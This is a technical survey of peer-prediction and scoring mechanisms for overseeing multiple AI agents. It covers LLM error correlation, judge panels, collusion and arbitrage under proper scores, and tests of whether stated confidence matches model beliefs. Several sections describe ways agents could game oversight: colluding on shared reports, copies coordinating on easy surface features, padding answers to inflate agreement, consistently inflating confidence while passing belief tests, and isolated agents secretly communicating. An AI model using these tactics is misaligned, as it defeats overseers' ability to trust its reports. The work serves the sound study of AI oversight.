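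The model receives real pairs, in which both responses concern the same document, and shuffled pairs, in which they concern different documents. The score is the share of real pairs it labels as real minus the share of shuffled pairs it labels as real. If it labels 80 percent of the real pairs and 10 percent of the shuffled pairs as real, the score is 0.7. Similarly, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts agreement across different questions from agreement on the same question.

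Robertson and Koyejo tested this on translations, summaries and peer reviews from ten datasets. They prompted some agents to be faithful and others to distort the content or make little effort. They then measured how often each method ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair in which one response was problematic. Guessing would give 0.5. The same-source score averaged 0.73, and the same model averaged 0.66 when acting as a judge, even though it could then see reference material. On peer reviews, the same-source score reached only 0.54, and two methods based on log-probabilities did worse than guessing.

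They also altered the surface form of the responses, for instance by changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting short codes at regular intervals. On summaries of Reddit posts, these changes reduced the same-source method's success from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The success of the methods based on log-probabilities fell from 0.69 and 0.64 to between 0.55 and 0.62.

Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge an important gap in the guarantee. The data processing inequality covers an agent that alters the answer its own evidence supports, but not one that pads its answer with material the other agents are likely to mention. For example, a reviewer could copy half of the patch into its review, which would make the common source obvious without adding insight. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test agents that deliberately maximize such overlap.

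### Peer Elicitation Games

Teams can also ask other models for verdicts on free text and score the verdicts instead of the text. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, one model writes an answer and three others, called discriminators, each label it correct or incorrect. The discriminators earn the determinant-based score for their verdicts, while the writer earns a reward for matching their majority vote. The program leaves the models' weights fixed and adjusts the probability of each verdict, multiplying it by $e^{\eta g}$ and rescaling, where $\eta$ is a step size and $g$ is the rate at which the expected reward rises with that probability.

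| Accuracy in percent | Best single discriminator before the game | Best other voting method | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The vote after the game was the most accurate on all four sets of questions. On the first three, its lead over the best single model was smaller than its lead over the other voting methods. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the final accuracy was still below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

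Chen and colleagues prove that honest verdicts are a dominant strategy if the conditions already given for the determinant-based score hold and the agents' errors are independent given the truth. They also give a theorem that training makes the verdicts converge to a unique, honest equilibrium. This theorem requires the much stronger assumptions that the agents start near honesty and stay there, and that the expected reward is concave in that region.

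The determinant-based reward isn't concave. Suppose a discriminator reports "correct" with probability $u$ when it judges an answer correct and with probability $v$ when it judges the answer wrong. Its expected reward is proportional to $(u-v)^2$, which is convex. Agents that start with $u>v$ may become honest, because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ increases the reward. But agents that start with $u<v$ would move toward reporting the opposite of their judgments, which earns the same reward as honesty. If $u=v$, the gradient is zero, so it gives the agent no direction in which to improve.

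The program also adjusts each discriminator's verdict on each question, using the other discriminators' verdicts on that question. The proof of honesty assumes that an agent's verdict depends only on its own evidence, which is no longer true of the final verdicts. On ARC-Challenge, the three discriminators started with accuracies of 82.9, 57.2 and 59.8 percent and ended between 85.0 and 86.2 percent. The weaker models probably improved by moving toward their peers' verdicts. That can make a vote more accurate, but it isn't evidence that the models revealed beliefs they already held.

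### Scoring a document claim by claim

A coordinator can treat each claim in a long text as a separate question. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses this approach in a method called Truthful Text Summarization, which chooses the web pages a search engine should summarize. To score a page, a language model first summarizes all the other pages and splits the summary into short claims, so the page can't choose the claims that determine its score. The model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.

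The method then scores the page with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, treating claims as questions. For pages $i$ and $j$, the average is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\eta_i\eta_j,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true and $\alpha$ is the share that a page addresses. $\eta$ is how much more often a page supports true claims than false ones. If both pages address every claim and are right with probability $p$, this is the same as the earlier formula for that rule. The coordinator drops pages with scores below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

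The author of a page gains when it is included, so the score has to make honest writing the best way to get it included. Jiang and colleagues prove that it does as the number of claims grows, under three main assumptions: the claims are independent and equally likely to be true, the pages' errors are independent given the truth, and the other pages are informative on average.

The guarantee is weak when the number of claims is limited. Suppose an author considers reversing half of a page's statements, and the team wants lying to gain at most 5 percent of the value of inclusion. Even if half the claims are true and every page is perfectly informative and addresses all of them, the theorem requires about 266 claims. A typical search summary contains far fewer. Jiang and colleagues preferred a fixed threshold because it gives predictable decisions, but they mention an alternative that doesn't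 need many claims. A team could include each page with a probability that rises linearly with its score. As in the forecasting contests, an author would then maximize the chance of selection by maximizing the expected score.

In the experiments, each question had four reliable documents, one document that argued for a wrong answer, and one with hidden instructions to the summarizing model. On 300 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, an ordinary summary contained the right answer 22.7 percent of the time. Keeping only claims with majority support raised this to 34.0 percent, and Truthful Text Summarization raised it to 70.7 percent. On ClashEval, which tests models with misleading documents, the corresponding figures were 3.3, 14.0 and 74.3 percent.

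These conditions favored the method because the four reliable documents agreed much more closely than independent web pages would. A language model had written all of them from the same reference answer. In another test, Jiang and colleagues added four documents that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement ranked these above the reliable documents, while Jiang and colleagues' method scored them near zero, because agreement that is the same for every claim cancels out. The test didn't include documents that all gave the same detailed false account.

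### Scoring text against a reference

The incentive is much simpler if a trusted reference text exists. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, scored students' peer reviews of homework against the instructor's reviews. A language model first listed the main points in the instructor's reviews of all submissions to a problem, such as a missing step in a proof. It then recorded whether each student's review agreed with, disagreed with or didn't mention each point. A proper scoring rule compared the student's positions with the instructor's, giving more credit for points that were right but unusual.

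An honest student doesn't have to worry about what other students will write, so there are no uninformative equilibria. The guarantee depends on the reference being right and on the language model reading both texts correctly. The scores matched the students' overall course grades more closely than the instructor's own scores for the reviews did.

Wu and Hartline also assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common it is. A student can therefore express uncertainty only by saying "I don't know" or leaving the point out. An agent that thinks a patch has a 0.7 chance of working can't report that probability.

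### From written answers to probabilities

The peer-prediction methods above have a similar limitation, because they elicit answers, verdicts or claims rather than an agent's probability of being right. A coordinator might ask A to include its confidence in its review, but mutual information doesn't depend on what the numbers mean. If A always writes "90 percent" when it believes 70, its review is just as informative to a scoring model that has learned this habit from A's earlier answers, so consistent inflation wouldn't lower A's score.

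The expert in Schoenebeck and Yu's rule does report a probability, but it is the probability of another agent's answer. A coordinator can convert this into a belief about the patch if it knows the other agent's error rates. When B's check is right 70 percent of the time and errs independently of A's evidence, an agent with belief $q$ expects B to answer "works" with probability

$$f=0.3+0.4q.$$

The coordinator asks A for $f$, scores it against B's verdict, and calculates $q=(f-0.3)/0.4$. A forecast of 0.58 means a belief of 0.7.

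This weakens the incentive. To appear to believe 0.75 instead of 0.7, A only has to raise its forecast from 0.58 to 0.60. Under the logarithmic score, this lowers A's score by about 0.0008 on average, roughly an eighth of the loss from the same exaggeration if the team tested the patch itself. Errors in the assumed accuracy of B's check also cause errors in the calculated belief.

If the agents write free text, the coordinator can also ask each of them for a separate probability on a precise question, such as whether the patch fixes the reported bug. To score A's probability, the coordinator can use a language model to extract a verdict on that question from each of the other agents' reviews, as in Truthful Text Summarization, and then apply the surrogate scoring of Liu and colleagues. The model's mistakes in reading the reviews count toward the peers' error rates, as long as those mistakes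 are independent of A's evidence given the true answer. The coordinator can also estimate the error rates from a sample of tested patches.

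## Guarding against shared errors and coordinated reports

Most rules that score agents against one another assume that the agents err independently given the truth. Language models can violate this assumption even when they aren't acting strategically, because models with similar training data tend to make similar mistakes. Agents can also coordinate their reports to score higher than honest agents would. Better scoring rules can discourage coordination, but they can't correct a mistake that every agent honestly reports.

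### How a shared mistake earns a reward

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The same formula works for any kind of wrong verdict. The table applies it to the two-check example, where each check is wrong 30 percent of the time, and compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5.

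| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.490 | 0.595 |
| Only one right | 0.420 | 0.210 |
| Both wrong | 0.090 | 0.195 |
| Average reward under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The correlation more than triples the reward, although it makes neither check more accurate. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can't remove the benefit of a shared mistake about one particular patch, because the mistake affects the score in the same way as shared evidence.

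The rule can even discourage an agent from improving. Suppose A finds a new check that is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently of B's check. If A reports the new check's result, the two agents agree on 66 percent of patches and A earns 0.16 on average. A earns more, 0.29 on average, by reporting the result of its old check, which shares B's mistakes.

A proper score based on real test results doesn't reward shared mistakes, but they still make the combined forecast less accurate. If both checks are positive and each agent honestly reports 0.7, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.845. With correlated errors, only $0.595/0.79$, or about 75 percent, of patches with two positive checks work.

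### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

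On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer made two models' mistakes about 7 points more similar, as did sharing an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Different developer names don't reliably indicate independent errors, either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

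Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement that would be expected given the models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67 percent of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, by 51 to 41 percent.

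More recent studies suggest that a large panel adds surprisingly little information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. By the same formula, a team of three would be worth 1.7, and no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong together.

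Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which they disagreed. But a separate test in which the judges compared pairs of responses gave almost the same result, 2.0 effective judges.

Errors in AI probability forecasts are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from luck, because if an event with a probability of 0.1 happens, every forecast that gave the true probability is off by 0.9 in the same direction. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from different questions.

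Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that every agent is wrong, in which case no vote can find the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, estimates of this risk based on pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions.

### Why agents gain by agreeing on a forecast

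Now suppose that the agents can coordinate. A believes a patch has a 0.6 chance of passing, B believes 0.8, and the team deducts each agent's squared error. If both report 0.7, their total loss falls whatever happens:

| | Total loss if the patch passes | Total loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Both report 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The saving is always half the squared difference between the two beliefs. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call such a sure gain arbitrage and prove that every strictly proper score for yes-or-no events allows it whenever the agents disagree.

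The tangent lines that define a proper score explain why. The slope of an agent's tangent is the difference between its payment if the patch passes and its payment if it fails. If both agents switch to the report whose slope is the average of their slopes, their combined payment changes by the same amount whether the patch passes or fails. That change is a gain because the curve is convex. Under the logarithmic score, the shared report is 0.71 and their combined payment rises by 0.049.

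Neither agent would do this alone. A expects to lose 0.01 by moving its own report to 0.7, and it expects B to gain 0.03 from B's move. The agents therefore have to share the gains, which is easy if one operator runs both agents or if the training reward is the sum of their scores.

The agents also have to know each other's beliefs. If A and B compare evidence and both come to believe 0.7, the same two reports are honest. The coordinator can't tell from the reports alone whether this happened.

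The plain average is 0.7 with or without collusion, but Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give several reasons to prevent collusion. The coordinator can no longer see the disagreement, which might have been a reason to run a test. It also can't apply its own weights. If it trusts A three times as much as B, it should get 0.65 but gets 0.70. The agents' track records also become indistinguishable. And the agents needn't choose the average, since any shared report between about 0.684 and 0.707 guarantees them a gain.

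### A contract without sure gains

With two agents, Hudson's zero-sum payment, each agent's own score minus the other's, already prevents arbitrage. With more agents, some of them could still profit at the expense of the rest. Neyman and Roughgarden solve this with a contract that, after rescaling, pays agent $i$

$$S(r_i,y)-(m-1)^2\,S(\bar r_{-i},y)+c\,\bar r_{-i}(y).$$

Here $S$ is the quadratic score, $m$ is the number of agents, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the others' reports, and $\bar r_{-i}(y)$ is the probability that this average gives to the actual outcome. The constant $c$ must be either negative or at least $2(m-1)^2$. Only the first term depends on agent $i$'s report, so an agent acting alone does best by reporting honestly.

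The second term makes the combined payment of any group depend only on the sum of its members' reports, given what outsiders report. The third ensures that changing this sum lowers the group's payment for at least one outcome. Suppose C reports 0.5 and $c=8$. A and B together earn the following:

| Reports of A and B | Combined payment if the patch passes | Combined payment if it fails |
|---|---|---|
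| 0.6 and 0.8 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 6.50 | 0.50 |

The agents can no longer guarantee a gain by coordinating their reports, but they can still expect one. Both think the patch will probably pass, so both expect their combined payment to rise if they claim certainty. A expects it to rise from 3.74 to 4.10, and B expects it to rise from 4.22 to 5.30. Neyman and Roughgarden call this expected arbitrage and leave open whether any contract can prevent it. The contract could therefore lead agents that pool their payments and accept risk to inflate their reports far more than an ordinary quadratic score would.

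In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) proposes hidden pairing to counter collusion. After the agents report, the coordinator pairs them at random and pays each agent its own score minus its partner's. However, Edwards's proof considers only colluders who end up as partners. If A and B are in different pairs, they still gain 0.02 together by both reporting 0.7. In a team of four, they are partners a third of the time, so their expected gain falls only to about 0.013. Hidden pairing costs almost nothing, but its protection shrinks as the team grows.

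### How copies can coordinate without messages

Isolating the agents should prevent them from comparing beliefs, though isolation can fail. The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating. An equilibrium argument compares A's options while B's behavior stays fixed. In the two-check example with a simple reward for agreement, if B is honest, A agrees with it 58 percent of the time by being honest and 50 percent of the time by always answering "works". But if A and B are copies with the same prompt, A may reasonably expect B to make the same decision. A then expects 58 percent agreement if both are honest and 100 percent if both always answer "works".

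Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives constant answers a score of zero, but copies of a model can still coordinate on a feature of the patch. Suppose both answer "works" whenever a patch changes fewer than 50 lines, which is true of half the patches and unrelated to whether they work. Their answers always match on the same patch and match half the time on different patches, so each copy scores 0.50, compared with 0.08 for honest agents. Copies are likely to notice the same features. Training could also produce this coordination without either copy reasoning about the other, because an update to a shared model changes both at once.

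People can find such patterns without talking to one another. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran an online game that lasted 20 or 30 rounds. Each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and then claimed to have one or the other. A peer-prediction rule paid the players according to one another's claims. The players couldn't exchange messages, but they saw a summary of earlier claims.

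In one version with three players, honest players earned an average of \$0.91 per round, while everyone could earn \$1.50 by always claiming to have M&M's. The share of games in which all the players did this rose from 8 to about 46 percent. In another version, everyone could earn \$1.50 by always claiming the same candy, whichever it was, and in 36 percent of games the players settled on the slightly more common one. In both versions, at most about 5 percent of games ended with everyone honest.

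Gao, Mao and colleagues then used four players and changed the payments so that identical constant answers were either unstable or paid very little. This stopped most players from coordinating on them, but the players didn't settle on honest reporting in any game. By contrast, two thirds of the players who received a flat \$0.90 per round reported honestly throughout. Those players played alone and learned which candy they had without any effort, so the result doesn't show that flat pay would make an agent run a diagnostic that takes a lot of work.

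### Flat pay with occasional checks

Agents can coordinate their reports using features that take little effort to observe, as when graders judge an essay by its length or grammar. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that if agents can see such features, no rule that uses only their reports, without information about how their evidence is distributed, can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward.

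They therefore consider checking some of the reports against a trusted evaluation. A designer could reward the unchecked reports using peer prediction or pay a constant for them. They prove that the constant payment needs fewer checks under a condition met by all the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of. It also gives the stronger guarantee, because an agent's reward doesn't depend on other agents.

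The two-check example suggests why. Suppose running a check costs an agent 0.05, and the team tests a share $\epsilon$ of the patches and pays 1 for each verdict that matches the test. An honest agent matches 70 percent of the time, and an agent that goes by the length of the patch matches 50 percent of the time. With a constant payment for untested patches, honesty pays if

$$0.2\,\epsilon\ge0.05,$$

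so the team has to test a quarter of the patches. If it uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the untested patches, agents that coordinate on length earn 0.50 on each of them and honest agents earn 0.08. The tests then have to make up for this difference as well, and honesty becomes the better-paying equilibrium only if the team tests at least 76 percent of the patches.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a scoring method by how much an agent's score changes with its effort, compared with the random variation in the score. This measure matters when the team ranks agents by score and pays the highest-ranked ones more. They cite evidence that, by this measure, peer prediction can do about as well as checking 20 percent of the tasks when agents already work fairly hard.

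Their model assumes that agents choose how hard to work and then truthfully report what they found. This makes it a good answer to the claim that peer scores are useless for motivating effort. But it also assumes that agents don't coordinate on features that are easy to observe, so a team that uses copies of one model should give more weight to the 2016 result.

### Testing what the agents agree on

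Many oversight systems investigate only when agents disagree, so they never examine a shared mistake. A team can avoid this by testing a random sample of the patches that all its agents approve. If all 59 patches in a sample pass, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the approved patches are broken. Finding a problem takes fewer tests when more of the patches are broken. In the example with correlated errors, about a quarter of the patches approved by both agents are broken, so ten tests would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one.

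These tests depend on the agents' reports. If the team also uses the tests for payment, it has to correct for this dependence, as with other audits, or keep a separate random sample for payment.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no tests. The team asks each agent about a claim and its opposite, such as "this patch fixes the bug" and "this patch leaves the bug in place". An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if A and B each accept both, they share an error. In experiments with 15 open models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check gave a lower bound of 11 percent without using any labels.

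The method requires twice as many questions, and it misses every pair of agents that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Training agents to be consistent would make this worse, because they would contradict themselves less often and the check would find fewer errors even if the agents made as many as before.

### Mixing model families

Using models from different developers, the most obvious remedy, has shown little measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' judgments and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

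Their formula shows why accuracy often matters more than low correlation. If two agents are each wrong 30 percent of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both are wrong from 0.166 to 0.145. Reducing each agent's error rate to 25 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers that probability to 0.130. A team that replaces a strong model with a weaker one to add diversity may therefore end up with more shared errors.

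Two other studies also found little benefit from model diversity. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models' errors in estimating unfamiliar quantities had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values, and errors weren't distinguishably more correlated within model families than between them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could be chance.

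Combining models can also produce less accurate answers than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

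### Using predictions of the other agents' answers

A coordinator can also try to correct for correlation when it combines the answers. One approach, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that is more common than the agents predicted. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use past answers instead of asking for predictions. They calculate how often one model gives each answer, given another model's answer. This requires many questions but no known outcomes.

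They prove that under their assumptions the surprisingly popular rule is less effective on average than a majority vote. It was designed for crowds with systematic biases, and they argue that such biases are weaker in language models. Their most accurate methods instead use the patterns of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy $x$. They then weight its vote by

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x},$$

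where $K$ is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2 and can outvote two models that are right 70 percent of the time, which have weights of 0.85 each.

With four strong models, the method raised accuracy on the MMLU questions from 89.3 percent under majority voting to 90.4 percent, though the best single model reached 91.0 percent. Accuracy rose more, from 17.2 to 24.8 percent, on questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option. The method also beat majority voting with eight models that included two from each family.

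The proof that these weights are optimal assumes independent errors, and a strong correlation can distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose A, B and C are each right 70 percent of the time. A and B are copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, while C errs independently. A and B agree on 79 percent of patches, and each agrees with C on 58 percent. If the coordinator assumes that all errors are independent, these rates imply accuracies of 88 percent for A and B and 61 percent for C. It would then give A and B each more than four times C's weight, although C is just as accurate and is the only one with independent evidence.

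Knowing the judges' true accuracies doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli found that even with access to the correct answers, established aggregation methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, ask the agents about one another. Suppose A and B estimate how many milliseconds a patch will add to a program's response time. Both have seen a benchmark that suggests 4. A's own profiling raises this by 3 and B's lowers it by 1, so they report 7 and 3. The best estimate from all the evidence is $4+3-1=6$, but the coordinator can't tell how much of the two reports comes from the benchmark they share.

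The coordinator can find out by asking A to predict B's report. A doesn't know what B's profiling found and expects it to make no difference on average, so A predicts 4. The coordinator subtracts 4 from each report to get 3 and −1, then counts the benchmark only once.

Once the team learns the actual response time, it pays B using a proper score that compares B's report with that time. It pays A using a proper score that compares A's prediction with B's report. B therefore has a reason to be honest whatever A says, and A has a reason to be honest because B is. Since this chain of payments ends in a real outcome, honesty is the only equilibrium, and the agents can't settle on a convention of uninformative reports instead. The argument covers only agents acting separately, so agents that pool their payments could still cheat.

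More complicated patterns of shared evidence take more questions. Frongillo and colleagues measure the worst-case error on a scale from 0, when the coordinator uses all the agents' evidence, to 1, when it might as well ignore them. With $n$ agents and at most $d$ questions in total, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is

$$1-\frac dn.$$

A team of three can thus reach zero with three questions, but some of these may ask an agent to predict an answer that is itself a prediction. The agents have to know how everyone's evidence is distributed, and a language model may not reason reliably about another model's prediction of a third model's answer. The theorems also apply to sums of independent pieces of evidence, not to probabilities of yes-or-no events. If the shared benchmark is wrong, the method keeps the coordinator from counting the mistake twice but doesn't remove it from the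 estimate.

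## Testing whether a report matches what the agent believes

Designers use each of these rules to make an agent's report equal its belief. To check whether a rule works on a trained model, a team has to measure the belief itself. The team can do this in at least five ways, which can produce different results for the same patch.

### Five candidates for a model's belief

Suppose agent A judges an existing patch, and the team wants to know what probability A gives to its passing the tests.

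| Candidate | How the team measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability of the word "passes" when A writes its verdict after reasoning | 0.97 |
| Sampling frequency | Makes A reason from scratch 20 times and counts the verdicts | 0.70 |
| Internal readout | Trains a probe on A's activations, using patches with known results | 0.62 |
| Choices | Asks A to merge or reject under various payoffs and finds the probability that best explains its decisions | 0.55 |
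| Neutral statement | Asks A for a probability when nothing depends on the answer | 0.85 |

These numbers are invented, but they could easily arise. By the time A writes its verdict, its reasoning has usually determined the next word, so the token probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning expressed a lot of doubt. Sampling frequency avoids this problem but can still overstate A's confidence. If A concludes in every run that the patch has a 0.6 chance of passing, it may answer "passes" 20 times out of 20.

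When a probe learns from known results, its reading is harder to interpret as the model's own belief because the labels bring in outside information, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. For example, the probe might learn that long patches often fail, even if A ignores length when it judges a patch.

An agent's choices depend on its preferences as well as its beliefs. If A rejects the patch, it may doubt that the patch works, or it may think a bad merge would be very harmful. As Wilder notes in *do llms have beliefs*, beliefs and preferences that are bizarre enough can rationalize any behavior. It is easy to get a neutral statement of belief from the agent, but training has shaped that statement too, sometimes by rewarding the stated confidence itself.

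The way researchers measure a model's confidence can change the conclusion. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.585 (fairly consistent) when they measured its confidence by sampling, but 0.039 (almost random) when they used token probabilities.

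A model's belief can also change as it reasons. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models start reasoning about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times from each start. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the starts. Part of what the team calls A's belief is therefore specific to a single run, and a fair comparison of two measures should start both from the same reasoning text.

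### How closely stated confidence follows token probabilities

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compares the confidence that 30 open models stated on a scale from 0 to 10 with the probability they gave to their chosen option on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135. When both measures were averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48, partly because models trained to follow instructions were higher on both. Among those models alone, this correlation was about zero.

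One reason is that these models' token probabilities cluster near 1 and their stated scores cluster near the top of the scale, so neither measure distinguishes well between questions. Their stated confidence was also less well calibrated than that of base models, which haven't had this training, with an average calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191.

This disagreement isn't evidence of dishonesty, because nothing in the study rewarded high numbers and token probabilities are often miscalibrated themselves. The study's prompt experiments matter more for an audit. Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant text to the prompt raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the token probabilities. So if an auditor adds a sentence about payoffs, reports could rise just because the prompt has an extra sentence.

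### Whether statements predict choices

Pal and colleagues asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's odds and asked it to bet. A model that believes the probability is 0.7 should bet on "yes" when the market's odds imply 0.5. The models bet on the side favored by their own probabilities at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

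The models may have adjusted their beliefs toward the market odds. But an agent that moves partway from 0.7 toward 0.5 still has a belief above 0.5, so this would explain smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side. The models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. However, the newest models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and later models do better on similar tests.

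Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions that must hold if a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices. They don't assume that the model's goal is to maximize a particular payoff.

One condition is that the choice gives no further information about the outcome once the stated probability is known. In symbols, for the choice $a$, outcome $\theta$ and stated probability $p$,

$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

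Suppose A reports a 0.7 probability of passing for each of a hundred patches, then merges 50 and rejects 50. If 85 percent of the merged patches pass and 55 percent of the rejected ones do, 70 percent pass overall, so A's reports are calibrated, but its choices of which patches to merge contain information missing from its reports.

The other condition is that, as the stated probability of passing rises, A shifts toward actions that are better when the patch passes. A may choose partly at random, as long as its choices follow this pattern overall. Yamin and colleagues prove that together these conditions capture everything one can test from reports, choices and outcomes without assuming the agent's preferences.

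They tested four models on four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. The choices contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. For Llama 4 Scout, adding the choice reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by 15 percent on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, the reduction was about 5 or 6 percent, and for two of them it could be due to chance. Choices moved in the right direction in 15 of the 16 combinations, although in six of those the evidence for a strict increase was inconclusive.

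Noise could cause an agent to fail the information test. If A reasons afresh in each conversation, its report and its choice are two imperfect measures of similar beliefs, so together they predict the outcome better than the report alone. Yamin and colleagues instead describe a rational agent that fails the test as one that must "know more than they say".

The tests also can't detect consistent inflation. Suppose A always reports 0.8 when it believes 0.6 and 0.9 when it believes 0.7. Its reports contain the same information as honest ones and rank events in the same order, so it passes both tests. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

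### Using bets to find the scale

To detect consistent inflation, the team has to know the probability at which A should act. Smolin and Wilder gave their models three equivalent instructions. For patches, the team could tell A to merge if the chance of passing exceeds one third, to treat a missed fix as twice as harmful as a bad merge, or to accept a bet that gains two points if the patch passes and loses one if it fails. An agent that follows the instructions should switch from rejecting to merging at the same believed probability under all three.

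They used 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then looked for a single hidden number $z$ for each case that would explain all the responses. For a yes-or-no choice, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

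with $\beta$ positive. The switching point is the value of $z$ at which the two choices are equally likely.

For the most capable models, $z$ predicted responses that the fit had not used, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Measured as improvement over chance, their stated probability alone predicted over 90 percent as well as all the other responses together. GPT-5.6 Terra began to act at close to the instructed probabilities, while weaker models often needed a higher probability when the choice was a bet. So a strong model's neutral statement is a good guide to its choices, at least when it has no reason to misreport.

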